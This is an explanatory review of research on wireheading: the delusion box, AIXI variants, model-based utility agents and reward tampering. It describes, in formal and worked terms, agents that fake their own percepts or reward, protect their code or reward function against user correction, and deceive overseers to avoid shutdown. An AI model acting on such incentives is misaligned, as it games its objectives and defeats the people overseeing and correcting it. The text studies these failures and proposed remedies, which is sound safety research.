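Addictive drugs offer a better test of that, because people can hear about a drug's effects before deciding whether to take it. Most people who have never taken heroin don't try to get any, although they have heard that it feels extraordinarily good. Their choice resembles refusing the experience machine, but a hedonist would probably refuse heroin too. It is illegal and can kill, and Robinson and Berridge report that between 25% and 40% of those who try it become addicted, so she would have to weigh a few wonderful evenings against a substantial chance of years of misery.

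Hibbard gives a different reason for avoiding drugs. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his motives depend on his model of the world. He predicts from that model that addiction would change what he wants, so that he would no longer value his health or his relationships with his wife and others close to him. Because he cares about these things now, he considers a future in which he no longer does to be a bad one. He proposes this as a natural way for an artificial agent to avoid wireheading too.

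If the drug were better, Hibbard's reason and the hedonist's would lead to different choices. Suppose one dose left you calmly happy for the rest of your life, with no craving and no damage to your health, but also made you indifferent to your spouse. A hedonist who looked only at her own well-being would have no reason to refuse it. Hibbard would still refuse, because he judges the result by what he cares about before taking the drug, not by how content he would be afterwards.

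Hibbard is describing his own motives, which is no evidence of how many other people think this way. Someone who has never been tempted by methamphetamine could also give the same explanation afterwards. But his explanation makes sense of the woman's pleas for someone to limit her access to the stimulator. When she pleaded, she was judging her future by her concern for her health and family, as Hibbard does, and trying to restrict herself while that concern still guided her choices. Her attempt failed because she already had the electrode, so judging the future by present concerns works best as a reason not to start.

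People who take addictive drugs do not always become addicted. Robinson and Berridge say that fewer than 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain go on to use them problematically, and that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. On their theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system lastingly more sensitive only in some people. These people may crave a drug years after giving it up, even if they sincerely want to stay off it and no longer expect to enjoy it much. They are overrepresented among clinic patients.

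### Paying for facts you will never see

Refusing drugs can't show whether people care about facts that make no difference to their experience, since addiction changes a person's experience a great deal. Wills are better evidence, because people leave money to grandchildren and charities knowing that they won't see how it is used. But a hedonist can reply that these people enjoy the thought of the gift while they are alive, or want to avoid a quarrel with their children.

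An experiment with real money could be more precise. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (2023), Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte study the question with what economists call a revealed preferences approach, inferring what people value from what they choose at a cost. The main difficulty for any such experiment is to change a fact while keeping the person's beliefs the same.

One way to do this is to have somebody else make the choice. Suppose a woman has written a poem and believes that a library is keeping it in a sealed archive, where nobody will read it. A stranger can pay £5 to have the poem really stored there, or keep the money and let the library shred it. The poet will believe and feel the same either way. If many strangers paid, they would be treating the truth of her belief as worth something. This is like the comparison between Molly and Polly, except that choosing reality now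 has a price, so the freebie problem no longer applies. Some strangers might pay only to avoid being party to a deception, but the experimenters could check this by seeing whether people still paid when the poet had no belief about what had happened to her poem.

Letting people choose for themselves is harder. If the poet takes £5 to have her own poem shredded, she can't go on believing that it is in the archive. Nozick's machine avoids this problem by making its users forget that they chose, which an experimenter can't do.

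## What formal models say about agents that can rewrite their inputs

Experimenters have to infer what people value from their choices, but a theorist can specify exactly what an agent values and calculate what it would choose. Ring and Orseau did this for the delusion box. They defined four agents that plan in the same way but value different things, and argued that three of them would use the box. They then let the environment alter the agents' code, which put the agents at risk.

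### How the agents choose

All four agents are variants of AIXI. In the equations below, h is the history so far, a is an action, o is a percept, and t is the step at which the agent is deciding. Letters written together form a sequence, so ha is the history h followed by the action a.

1. The agent takes the action a for which v(ha) is highest.
2. v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao), where Σ adds up the results for every possible percept o.
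3. v(h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + max v(ha), where k is the number of steps in h and max picks out the best next action.

The function v gives the value of a history or an action. The second equation defines an action's value as the average value of the histories it could lead to, each weighted by ρ(o | ha), the probability the agent gives to receiving o next. The agent derives these probabilities from a prior weight it assigns to every program that might be its environment, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that would have produced the history h. The third equation defines a history's value as its own utility, u(h), plus the value of the best action that can follow it. The horizon function w sets the weight that an agent deciding at step t gives to utility at step k.

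Suppose a chess program has one move left, and one possible move has a 0.7 probability of producing the signal for a win. If that signal has a utility of 1 and every other signal has a utility of 0, the move is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. With more moves left, the program would have to calculate the value of the last one first and work backwards.

The box matters because u takes a history as its input, and a history contains only actions and percepts. The board can therefore affect utility only through the readings the program receives. The four agents differ only in u and w. In the table, m is a fixed number of steps.

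| Agent | Utility of a history | When utility counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equally for the next m steps, then not at all |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Half as much with each further step |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicted its percept correctly, otherwise 0 | Equally for the next m steps, then not at all |
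| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more environments | Only at the step exactly m steps ahead |

### Adding the box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into the delusion box and an inner environment. For the chess program, the inner environment holds the board and the opponent. The inner environment produces a percept e, and the agent receives o = d(e), where d is a function that the agent chooses. Each action therefore has two parts, a move on the board and a program for d. At first d(e) = e. The agent can then choose a d that changes only the reward, or one that replaces the whole percept.

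Designers already know of simpler shortcuts than the delusion box. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which is meant to make it explore. The robot soon learns that it can earn just as much by turning in circles. Its designers could fix this with a better scoring rule. But a better rule can't fix the delusion box if it still scores only what the agent receives, because the agent can use the box to give itself whatever inputs the rule rewards.

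The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. It treats an inner environment with a box attached as one more environment it might be in. Ring and Orseau write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to there being a box, and they assume it has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their argument requires.

### The reward maximiser

Let r be the average reward per step that the agent expects if there is a box and the agent doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the minimum possible value of using the box with the maximum possible value of not using it.

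If there is a delusion box, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step, and if there isn't, trying to use it brings at least 0, so using the box is worth at least P(DB). Not using it brings r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't, so that option is worth at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)), which equals 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

The agent will use the box, at the latest, when the first quantity exceeds the second:

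P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r)

P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 1/2 for a program that never wins (r = 0), 2/3 at r = 0.5, and 10/11, or about 91%, at r = 0.9. It rises because a stronger player has less to gain from the box and so must be more confident that the box exists. The threshold approaches 1 as r does, since a program that always wins gains nothing by faking a win.

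These thresholds are conservative because they rest on the very unlikely assumption that an honest agent gets perfect reward when there is no box. If acting honestly earns r whether or not there is a box, the agent should try to use the box whenever P(DB) exceeds r, so the three thresholds fall to 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

They fall much further if the agent can try the box for one step and go back to chess if nothing happens. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and r = 0.9. A failed test loses it at most 0.9 in reward. A successful one raises its total reward from about 900 to about 1,000. The test is then worth making if P(DB) is above roughly 0.9%, provided that trying the box is harmless and immediately shows whether it works.

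It follows almost immediately from the definition of a reward maximiser that it would use the box, and Ring and Orseau say this follows "trivially". According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The derivation adds a threshold and shows that the conclusion depends little on the details. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the conclusion holds for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's. Ring and Orseau add that it would also hold for a Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Everitt and Hutter later used a simpler version in which d acts on the reward alone.

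The result is also a problem for one definition of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a measure of universal intelligence in which an agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In an environment with a delusion box, a program that sends itself false wins scores higher on this measure than one that plays chess brilliantly.

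### The goal seeker and the prediction seeker

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no rewards, but that does not by itself make it safer. They define its goal by its percepts, so it acts to receive the readings that count as success.

Suppose these are three messages in a row from the referee, announcing checkmate, confirming the result and closing the game. The program can make the box produce them in three steps, while a real win would take ten. Because utility halves with each step, a success after three steps is worth 1/8 and a success after ten is worth 1/1,024. The program might be wrong about the box, so using it is worth at least 1/8 times P(DB), the probability the program assigns to there being a box. Playing on is worth at most 1/1,024, so the program will use the box once P(DB) is above 1/128, or about 0.8%.

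In general, if faking success takes s steps and real success takes l, the threshold is 2^(s − l). If a real win takes four steps instead of ten, the program has to be more than 50% sure. If it takes three, the threshold is 1 and, under this argument, the program has no reason to cheat.

The threshold in the first example is very low partly because the program discounts later utility steeply. If utility lost only 1% of its value with each step, the seven steps saved would make little difference, and the threshold would be about 93%. A goal seeker with that lower discount rate will still use the box when the box is nearly certain to exist, but not when its existence is only a remote possibility.

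The prediction seeker aims to predict its next percept correctly. It always predicts the most probable percept, so when it is wrong, the actual percept had a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half the weight of the environments that were still possible. If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent can make only about 20 mistakes before it has eliminated every other environment, because halving 1 twenty times gives about one in a million.

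Learning that there is some kind of box takes fewer mistakes than learning exactly what the environment is like. If all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, about three mistakes are enough. The agent can then set the box to send the same reading forever and never make another mistake. If it kept studying the opponent instead, it would probably make several more.

The reward maximiser can overwrite its reward alone and still see the board, but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their readings, so they can no longer see the board.

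### Why the knowledge seeker stays out

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the knowledge seeker, a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to reward it and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. Its utility for a history h is −ρ(h), so it prefers histories that few of the environments it considered possible would have produced.

Suppose the chess program starts with eight equally likely environments, six of which contain a box. If it sets the box to report a win at every step, and the wins arrive, it can rule out the two environments without a box. But the remaining six all predict the same endless series of wins, so no later reading can distinguish between them. ρ(h) stays at 6/8 and utility at −0.75. If the program instead leaves its readings alone and each one eliminates half the remaining environments, three readings reduce ρ(h) to 1/8 and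 raise utility to −0.125.

The agent wrote the instructions for the box, so it already knows what will come out. It might still try the box once, because finding out whether it works also provides knowledge. Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will not use the box "consistently". Their argument is about an ideal agent that knows its true environment when it plans but still scores histories by the original ρ. They expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave in much the same way.

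The knowledge seeker values learning about the world, but it doesn't care how the world goes. In a game, it would play a losing move if the opponent's reply were harder to predict, and once it had learned everything about the opponent, it would have no reason to win. A knowledge seeker in charge of a hospital might withhold a treatment to see what happened.

Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best suited to general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But it does so only if they wanted nothing except exploration. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas people want agents that pursue many different aims without deluding themselves. The next section covers his alternative, the utility agent.

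### Knowledge and noise

A percept can be improbable because the agent does not know which environment it is in or because the environment itself is random. Ring and Orseau consider only the first case, because they treat every environment as a deterministic program.

Suppose an agent that seeks improbable histories has two coins. It knows that the first is fair and that the second has the same face on both sides, but not which face. Either coin has an even chance of landing heads on the first toss, so the agent has no preference between them at that point. After one toss of the double-faced coin, the agent can predict every later toss, so tossing it again doesn't make the history any less probable. Each toss of the fair coin halves the probability of the history, which falls to 1/1,024 after ten tosses. The agent will therefore toss the fair coin for as long as it can, even though it learns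 nothing by doing so.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this by changing what the agent values. Their agent seeks information gain, which is how much a percept reduces its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The first toss of the double-faced coin rules out one of two equally likely possibilities, so the agent gains one bit. A toss of the fair coin doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so the gain is zero. Orseau and his colleagues show that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

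Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared computable approximations of both kinds of agent in small simulated mazes. Agents that seek improbable percepts, including one with the same −ρ utility as Ring and Orseau's, are vulnerable to a square that produces random readings, and can stay there instead of exploring. With one way of modelling the maze, they also stayed at a square that paid out rewards at random. Once they had found it, they knew everything else about the maze, so the payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. Their utility functions gave no weight to the reward, though an observer might have concluded that they wanted it.

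With a more open-ended model of the maze, the agent that seeks information gain walked past the reward and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. With the simpler model, it had nothing left to learn once it found the reward, so it wandered at random.

These results limit the argument about the box, because that argument assumes the box runs a deterministic program, whose output the agent can predict. If the box could also generate random readings, Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker would have a good reason to watch them. The later agent would not, since it would learn no more about the world from random readings than from constant ones.

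Even without noise, an agent that seeks surprise can fail to seek knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe an agent choosing between two actions in a world that may stop at any moment. The first action would reveal which of two environments the agent is in, but there is a 90% chance that the world stops first. The second produces the same reading in both environments, with a 50% chance of stopping. Unless it corrects for the chance of stopping, an agent that seeks the most uncertain outcome scores these actions at about 0.43 and 0.5, so it picks the second, from which it can't learn anything.

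### When the environment can alter the agent's code

Up to this point, using the box carries no risk, because the agents are immortal. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An action now has a third part, the code that the agent proposes to run next, and the percept includes the code that it will actually run.

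For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It has some reason to explore, because understanding dangers helps it avoid them, but it may stop too soon. Suppose pressing a certain button deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it would never find out if the button later became harmless or even useful.

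Ring and Orseau then argue that a reward maximiser with a box behaves exactly like the survival agent, in a special case with two conditions:

- The environment can either leave the code alone or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that makes the same move forever and sets the box to report a reward of 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still receive all the information that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

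While the agent's original code is running, it sets the box to output a reward of 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Both agents weight future steps in the same way, so the same plan is best for both.

Even without a delusion box, a reward maximiser has a reason to protect its code, because it needs the code to keep earning reward, but it also has reasons to take risks. Suppose a chess program has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by playing safely. A bolder style would earn 0.9 per step, but carries a 10% chance that the environment immediately replaces its code. The expected reward is 60 for playing safely and 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 for playing boldly, so the program takes the risk. With the box, it can give itself a reward of 1 per step and get 100 by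 staying safe. A 10% chance of losing its code would reduce that to 90, so it has no reason to take the risk for a better result on the board.

Ring and Orseau think that this special case has a more general meaning. It probably does, but the two agents are not exactly alike once other changes to the code are possible. If an engineer corrects a harmless spelling mistake in the code, the survival agent's utility drops to 0 because its code is no longer the original. The reward maximiser loses nothing as long as the new program, whatever it is, keeps the box reporting 1. It would also have reason to protect the box itself if anything could interfere with it, but nothing can in Ring and Orseau's model.

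Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider the related danger that an agent might rewrite its goal into something trivial and then try only to survive. They conclude that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current goal. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser already does both, but it still uses the delusion box because its current goal is to receive reward, and the box makes that easy without changing the goal.

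*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about real systems. It argues that an agent that maximises all its future reward would want to make sure that people neither switch it off nor stop it tampering with its reward. The mere possibility of tampering later would therefore give it a strong motive to preserve itself and to deceive people in the meantime. Ring and Orseau's result doesn't include the motive to deceive, because their model has no overseers for the agent to mislead. The paper's argument assumes that training on reward produces an agent that goes on trying to maximise reward, which Turner disputes.

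The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder choice when they can lose their code, because using the delusion box blinds them to danger. A goal seeker might look for safety before using the box to fake its success. Ring and Orseau suggest it could find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may instead reach the goal without the box if that is safe, but the box becomes more attractive when that route is dangerous. The prediction seeker has to observe the world to survive longer, but each observation risks a wrong prediction.

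The knowledge seeker also needs to survive, because it can't learn anything if a simpleton takes its place. Ring and Orseau expect this to make it more timid. It doesn't turn into a survival agent, though, because an agent that hid in a cellar forever would keep its code but learn almost nothing.

### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and say these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, though they look formal. The lack of rigour matters more for some agents than for others. The algebra for the reward maximiser is easy to check. For the survival agent, Ring and Orseau argue only that the best possible plans coincide, then call it reasonable to assume that an agent still learning about its environment would come to behave the same way.

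The assumption that the agent has learned about the box is more questionable. Hibbard says that exploring can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as necessary, but Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI doesn't explore enough to overcome every bias in its initial beliefs. If a chess program begins almost certain that touching its sensor settings will permanently end its reward, it will leave them alone and won't discover its mistake by experiment, though it might still learn about the box in some other way, perhaps from a technical manual. The derivation therefore applies only to reward maximisers that come to believe in the box, and some may never do so.

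The agents are also incomputable. Ring and Orseau chose them because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. Leike and Hutter prove that nearly optimal knowledge seekers are computable in a weak sense. A program can keep revising its answer until it gets close to the right one, but nobody can tell when it has. A real machine has to act long before then, so it might overlook a delusion box that AIXI would use, or use one that AIXI would leave alone.

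Finally, the model puts only part of the agent inside the world. The environment can rewrite the agent's code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the original AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running them. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model goes further and treats the whole agent as a collection of bits in the computation that produces the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model may capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that much can be learned about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

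Wyeth and Hutter tried a smaller change themselves, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. If an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the same failure.

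## Agents whose goals are about the state of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, goal seeker and prediction seeker all use the delusion box because it can produce everything they value. Hibbard proposed an agent that builds a model of the world from experience and scores outcomes by the state of the world in that model. This agent gains nothing by faking its percepts, because an agent that knows it has rigged its own sensors doesn't treat their readings as evidence about the world.

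Hibbard got the idea by asking how people avoid deluding themselves. For example, he wants his dogs to be happy. As he wrote, he couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film that evening would change what he saw and heard but not his beliefs about the dogs, because he would treat the film as evidence about a made-up world.

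### Scoring rewards and scoring states

Everitt and Hutter describe both kinds of agent in the same notation, where a is an action and s is a state of the world that might follow it, including the state of the agent's sensors. B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to reaching s if it takes a, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to receiving the reward r in s.

Reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

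Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

The reward maximiser's formula sums over every state and every reward, while the utility agent's formula sums only over states. The reward r doesn't appear in the utility agent's formula, so a higher reward can't make an action more valuable to that agent.

Suppose a chess program has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing if it plays on. It could instead spend time rigging its sensor to report a win, which would reduce its actual chance of winning to 50%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, playing on is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both kinds of agent. Rigging the sensor is worth 1 to the reward maximiser, because the sensor will report a win. It is worth only 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the utility agent, which therefore plays on.

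Everitt and Hutter's formula takes the states and their probabilities as given, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn them. It looks for the program that best explains its experience, favouring programs that are short and that make its past percepts likely given its past actions. It then uses that program to estimate the parts of the world it can't see. The utility of a history is the average utility of the world's possible hidden states, weighted by their probability given that history.

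Utility is therefore still a function of the history, but Hibbard calculates it from the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If the agent set the box to report a win, its history includes that action, which can explain the report in the agent's model even if nobody won.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a switch that stays on or off for four steps, then moves to a random position. The agent scores 1 for correctly guessing the next position and 0 otherwise. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it can't see the switch and its average falls to 0.5. In his other example, the agent has to guess a variable that it never observes. It can work this variable out from two that it observes, but the pattern connecting them breaks 1% of the time,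 so it has to keep watching.

These agents stay out of the box because they need information, not because they mind being deceived. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it could leave the box on permanently without doing its task any worse. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the point for agents in general.

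Everitt and Hutter argue that if an agent's utility depends only on the part of the world outside its sensors, the condition of the sensors does not itself count towards utility, so the agent has no reason to tamper with them as an end in itself. But the argument fails if the goal is about the sensors. Whether a sensor reports a win is a fact about the state of the world, so a designer could give a utility agent the goal of making its sensor report a win. That agent would rig its sensor as readily as any reward maximiser.

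A programmer who writes a chess program's goal directly can avoid this mistake. The danger is greater for an agent that learns its goal from rewards, because the goal of receiving high rewards fits every reward it could get, whether genuine or faked. Everitt and Hutter reply that such a goal may start with too low a probability to affect the agent's choices. They also suggest considering only goals that add up the value of many small parts of the world. If a goal gives equal weight to the comfort of people in 1,000 rooms, and the sensors occupy one room, tampering with the sensors can change the total by at most a thousandth. This works only if people care about all the parts roughly equally, so it doesn't help with chess, where the player cares about one board.

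### Learning what to value

A goal for chess is easy to write down, but "make people happy" is not. A designer would have to express that goal in terms of the agent's own representation of the world, which may be as hard to read as the inside of a neural network. Designers can avoid this problem by using reward, since people only have to give the agent more of it when they are satisfied.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, tried to keep this advantage without making reward the agent's goal. His agent assigns a probability to each of a pool of possible utility functions, based on what it has observed. It scores a possible future by averaging the utilities that these functions assign to it, weighted by the functions' probabilities.

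Suppose a household robot is 80% sure that its owner wants a box of old letters thrown away. Throwing them away is worth 1 if she wants that and −10 if she doesn't, and keeping them is worth 0. The expected value of throwing them away without asking is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the robot should not do it. If it asks first and throws them away only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.8. The robot has a reason to ask because it doesn't yet know what its goal should be.

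An agent that learns its goal from evidence may be able to influence the evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when this is a problem for certain kinds of agent and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and Hutter studied the problem for agents that learn from reward, an approach they call value reinforcement learning.

In their version of the chess example, a referee who knows the true goal looks at the board and issues a reward. The program's sensor passes the reward on unless the program has tampered with the sensor. The program doesn't know the true goal, so it treats each reward as evidence of what that goal is. If it receives a reward of 1 in some position, it rules out every goal that doesn't give that position a value of 1.

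The program is considering two goals:

| Possible goal | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid losing (the true goal) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

It can move to either position and also decide what its sensor will report. Suppose it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to report 1. Only the goal of losing gives a lost position the value 1, so the program would then be certain that this was its goal:

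(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The lost position is worth 1 under that goal. The neutral position is worth 0 whichever goal is right, so the program prefers to lose and fake the reward, making the evidence support the goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always makes the same choices as a reward maximiser, even though it learns its goal. When it receives a reward, it rules out every goal that would give its situation a different value. An action's expected utility therefore equals its expected reward.

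Their solution restricts which actions the agent may take. The agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward implied by its beliefs about the goal. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every state the action might lead to. If the program loses and fakes the reward, it is certain that its sensor will report a 1, but its beliefs about the goal imply only a 1/3 chance of a 1 in a lost position, so it is not allowed to take this action.

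The program may still lose with an honest sensor. Since it can no longer choose what the evidence will show, it has to use its present beliefs to value the result:

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

The neutral position is still worth 0, so the program now chooses it.

Any action that passes the test leaves the agent's *expected* beliefs about its goal unchanged. If the program lost honestly, it would have a 1/3 chance of becoming certain that losing was the goal and a 2/3 chance of ruling this out, which averages to the 1/3 it started with. Everitt and Hutter adapted the requirement from a principle of Armstrong's and illustrate it with checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk, although seeing milk should. Tampering with the reward is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

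The designers only have to compare two of the agent's predictions. They don't have to list which actions count as wireheading, or examine the agent's internal workings to see whether it has altered its sensors. But the test doesn't catch all tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 passes it in the neutral position, where the predicted reward is 0 under both goals. The agent might disable its sensor this way by accident, though it has nothing to gain from doing so.

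Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. There were ten possible goals, and rewards ranged from −3 to 3. The sensor could report rewards accurately, reverse their signs, always report −3 or always report 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent accurately inferred the probabilities of the ten goals, and under most settings the test allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

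The restricted agent could do this because the experimenters had given it two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. With ten goals and seven possible rewards, two is the minimum. By the same formula, an agent considering a million goals would need at least 143,000 such states, and someone would have to be sure the sensor was accurate in each one. The theory also covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter call it a tentative starting point, and leave open how well it works if the agent's two sets of predictions match only approximately.

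### Judging a future by present goals

A seemingly simpler design has the agent score every future by its current beliefs about its goal. The agent would then gain nothing from fake evidence. But once real evidence had changed its beliefs, it would pursue a somewhat different goal, which would be a loss by its present beliefs. Everitt and Hutter point out that such an agent would try to avoid learning, and might even remove its own ability to learn.

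Everitt and colleagues examined this kind of choice in their 2016 paper on agents that can rewrite themselves. They imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers that a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it judges the future:

- If it judges by the goals it would then have, it types the command. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, its future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, and no amount of good chess could be worth more.
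- If it judges by its present goal but doesn't foresee how the command would change its play, it is indifferent. It might type the command, or damage its own circuits, without expecting any difference.
- If it judges by its present goal and foresees the effect, it doesn't type the command, because a successor that was content with any position would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues call the first program "hedonistic", although nothing in the model feels pleasure. It chooses actions that lead to situations it will rate highly when they occur. The last program judges future situations by its current goals, as Hibbard does when he rejects methamphetamine because of what he cares about now.

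Hibbard had shown that an agent which judges by its present goal has no need to change that goal, assuming that it rewrites itself only for a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that even if the agent breaks ties at random, every rewrite will leave it acting as well by its original goal as before.

This result holds for bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers make a mistake in the goal and try to correct it, the agent judges the correction by the mistaken goal and resists. It may also stop itself from exploring, since exploring usually looks worse than its other options under its current beliefs.

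The same idea applies to a reward-based agent. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes an agent that simulates the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which incentives this design removes. They distinguish between tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, and tampering with the information that the function receives, as the delusion box does.

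They illustrate tampering with the function in a small grid world, where a robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts by rewarding rocks. If the robot visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The robot can also change the function itself by stepping on certain other squares. The best strategy depends on how the robot plans:

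| How the robot plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the other squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if it would always keep it | Neither avoids the user nor changes the function itself, and collects diamonds once corrected |
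| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

A robot that uses its present reward function has no reason to rewrite it, but does have a reason to protect it, unless the robot also disregards future changes to the function. A robot that disregards these changes accepts corrections, but for the same reason it makes no effort to protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to guard the function or to let the user change it.

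The robot that learns from the user has no reason to distort what the user tells it, but it has a reason to get more information, so it might interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. In another design, the robot uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless plan, such as going to the user and staying there. The robot can't influence that function, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that plan.

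All these conclusions assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the robot does. If other agents could read the function, the robot might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

The AI researcher Abram Demski calls the problem these agents solve the easy problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, the designers already have a function that scores outcomes correctly, and they need to make the agent use it to judge outcomes instead of trying to make its output high. The hard problem arises when nobody can write such a function. People might then want an agent that satisfies a particular person, without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. Making the agent judge futures by its present goal would not help if the goal were "she approves", because flattering or drugging her might achieve that goal. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent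 is an attempt at the hard problem, but their model includes a referee who always reports the true value of the board and whom the program can't influence.

### Pointing the goal at the world

Even when designers know what they want an agent to achieve, they have to connect that goal to something in the agent's model of the world. In Hibbard's proposal, they can't do this in advance because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Instead, they provide a specification, such as a description, a photograph or a recording, and the agent looks for whatever in its model matches it. His example is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find both John Smith and his health in a model that no person designed.

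The specification may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard accepts that his approach can't work in an arbitrary environment, but thinks it should work in the physical world, since designers know that the world contains people, buildings and crops. This reply is reasonable for things that are easy to recognise, but weaker for health. An agent whose goal is about the state of the world could still match "health" to the wrong part of it, such as a normal set of test results, and then keep the results normal while John Smith became ill.

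A goal can easily remain tied to percepts, even in recent robots. In 2025 researchers at Meta used V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, to control robot arms. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the model converts into an internal representation. The robot chooses the actions whose predicted result comes closest to that representation. The goal is a point in a learned world model, but it still concerns what the camera will show. If the model could predict that holding a picture in front of the camera would match the goal as well as moving a cup, the robot would have no reason to prefer moving the cup.

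Everitt and colleagues consider a similar trick in another version of their grid world. The robot sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area, its best plan is to cover its view of all four squares with pictures and walk to the goal area. Following Hibbard, they suggest basing the reward on what the robot *believes* about the diamonds. The robot can clear its lens later, and to predict what it would see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so its beliefs can stay accurate even when what it sees is false.

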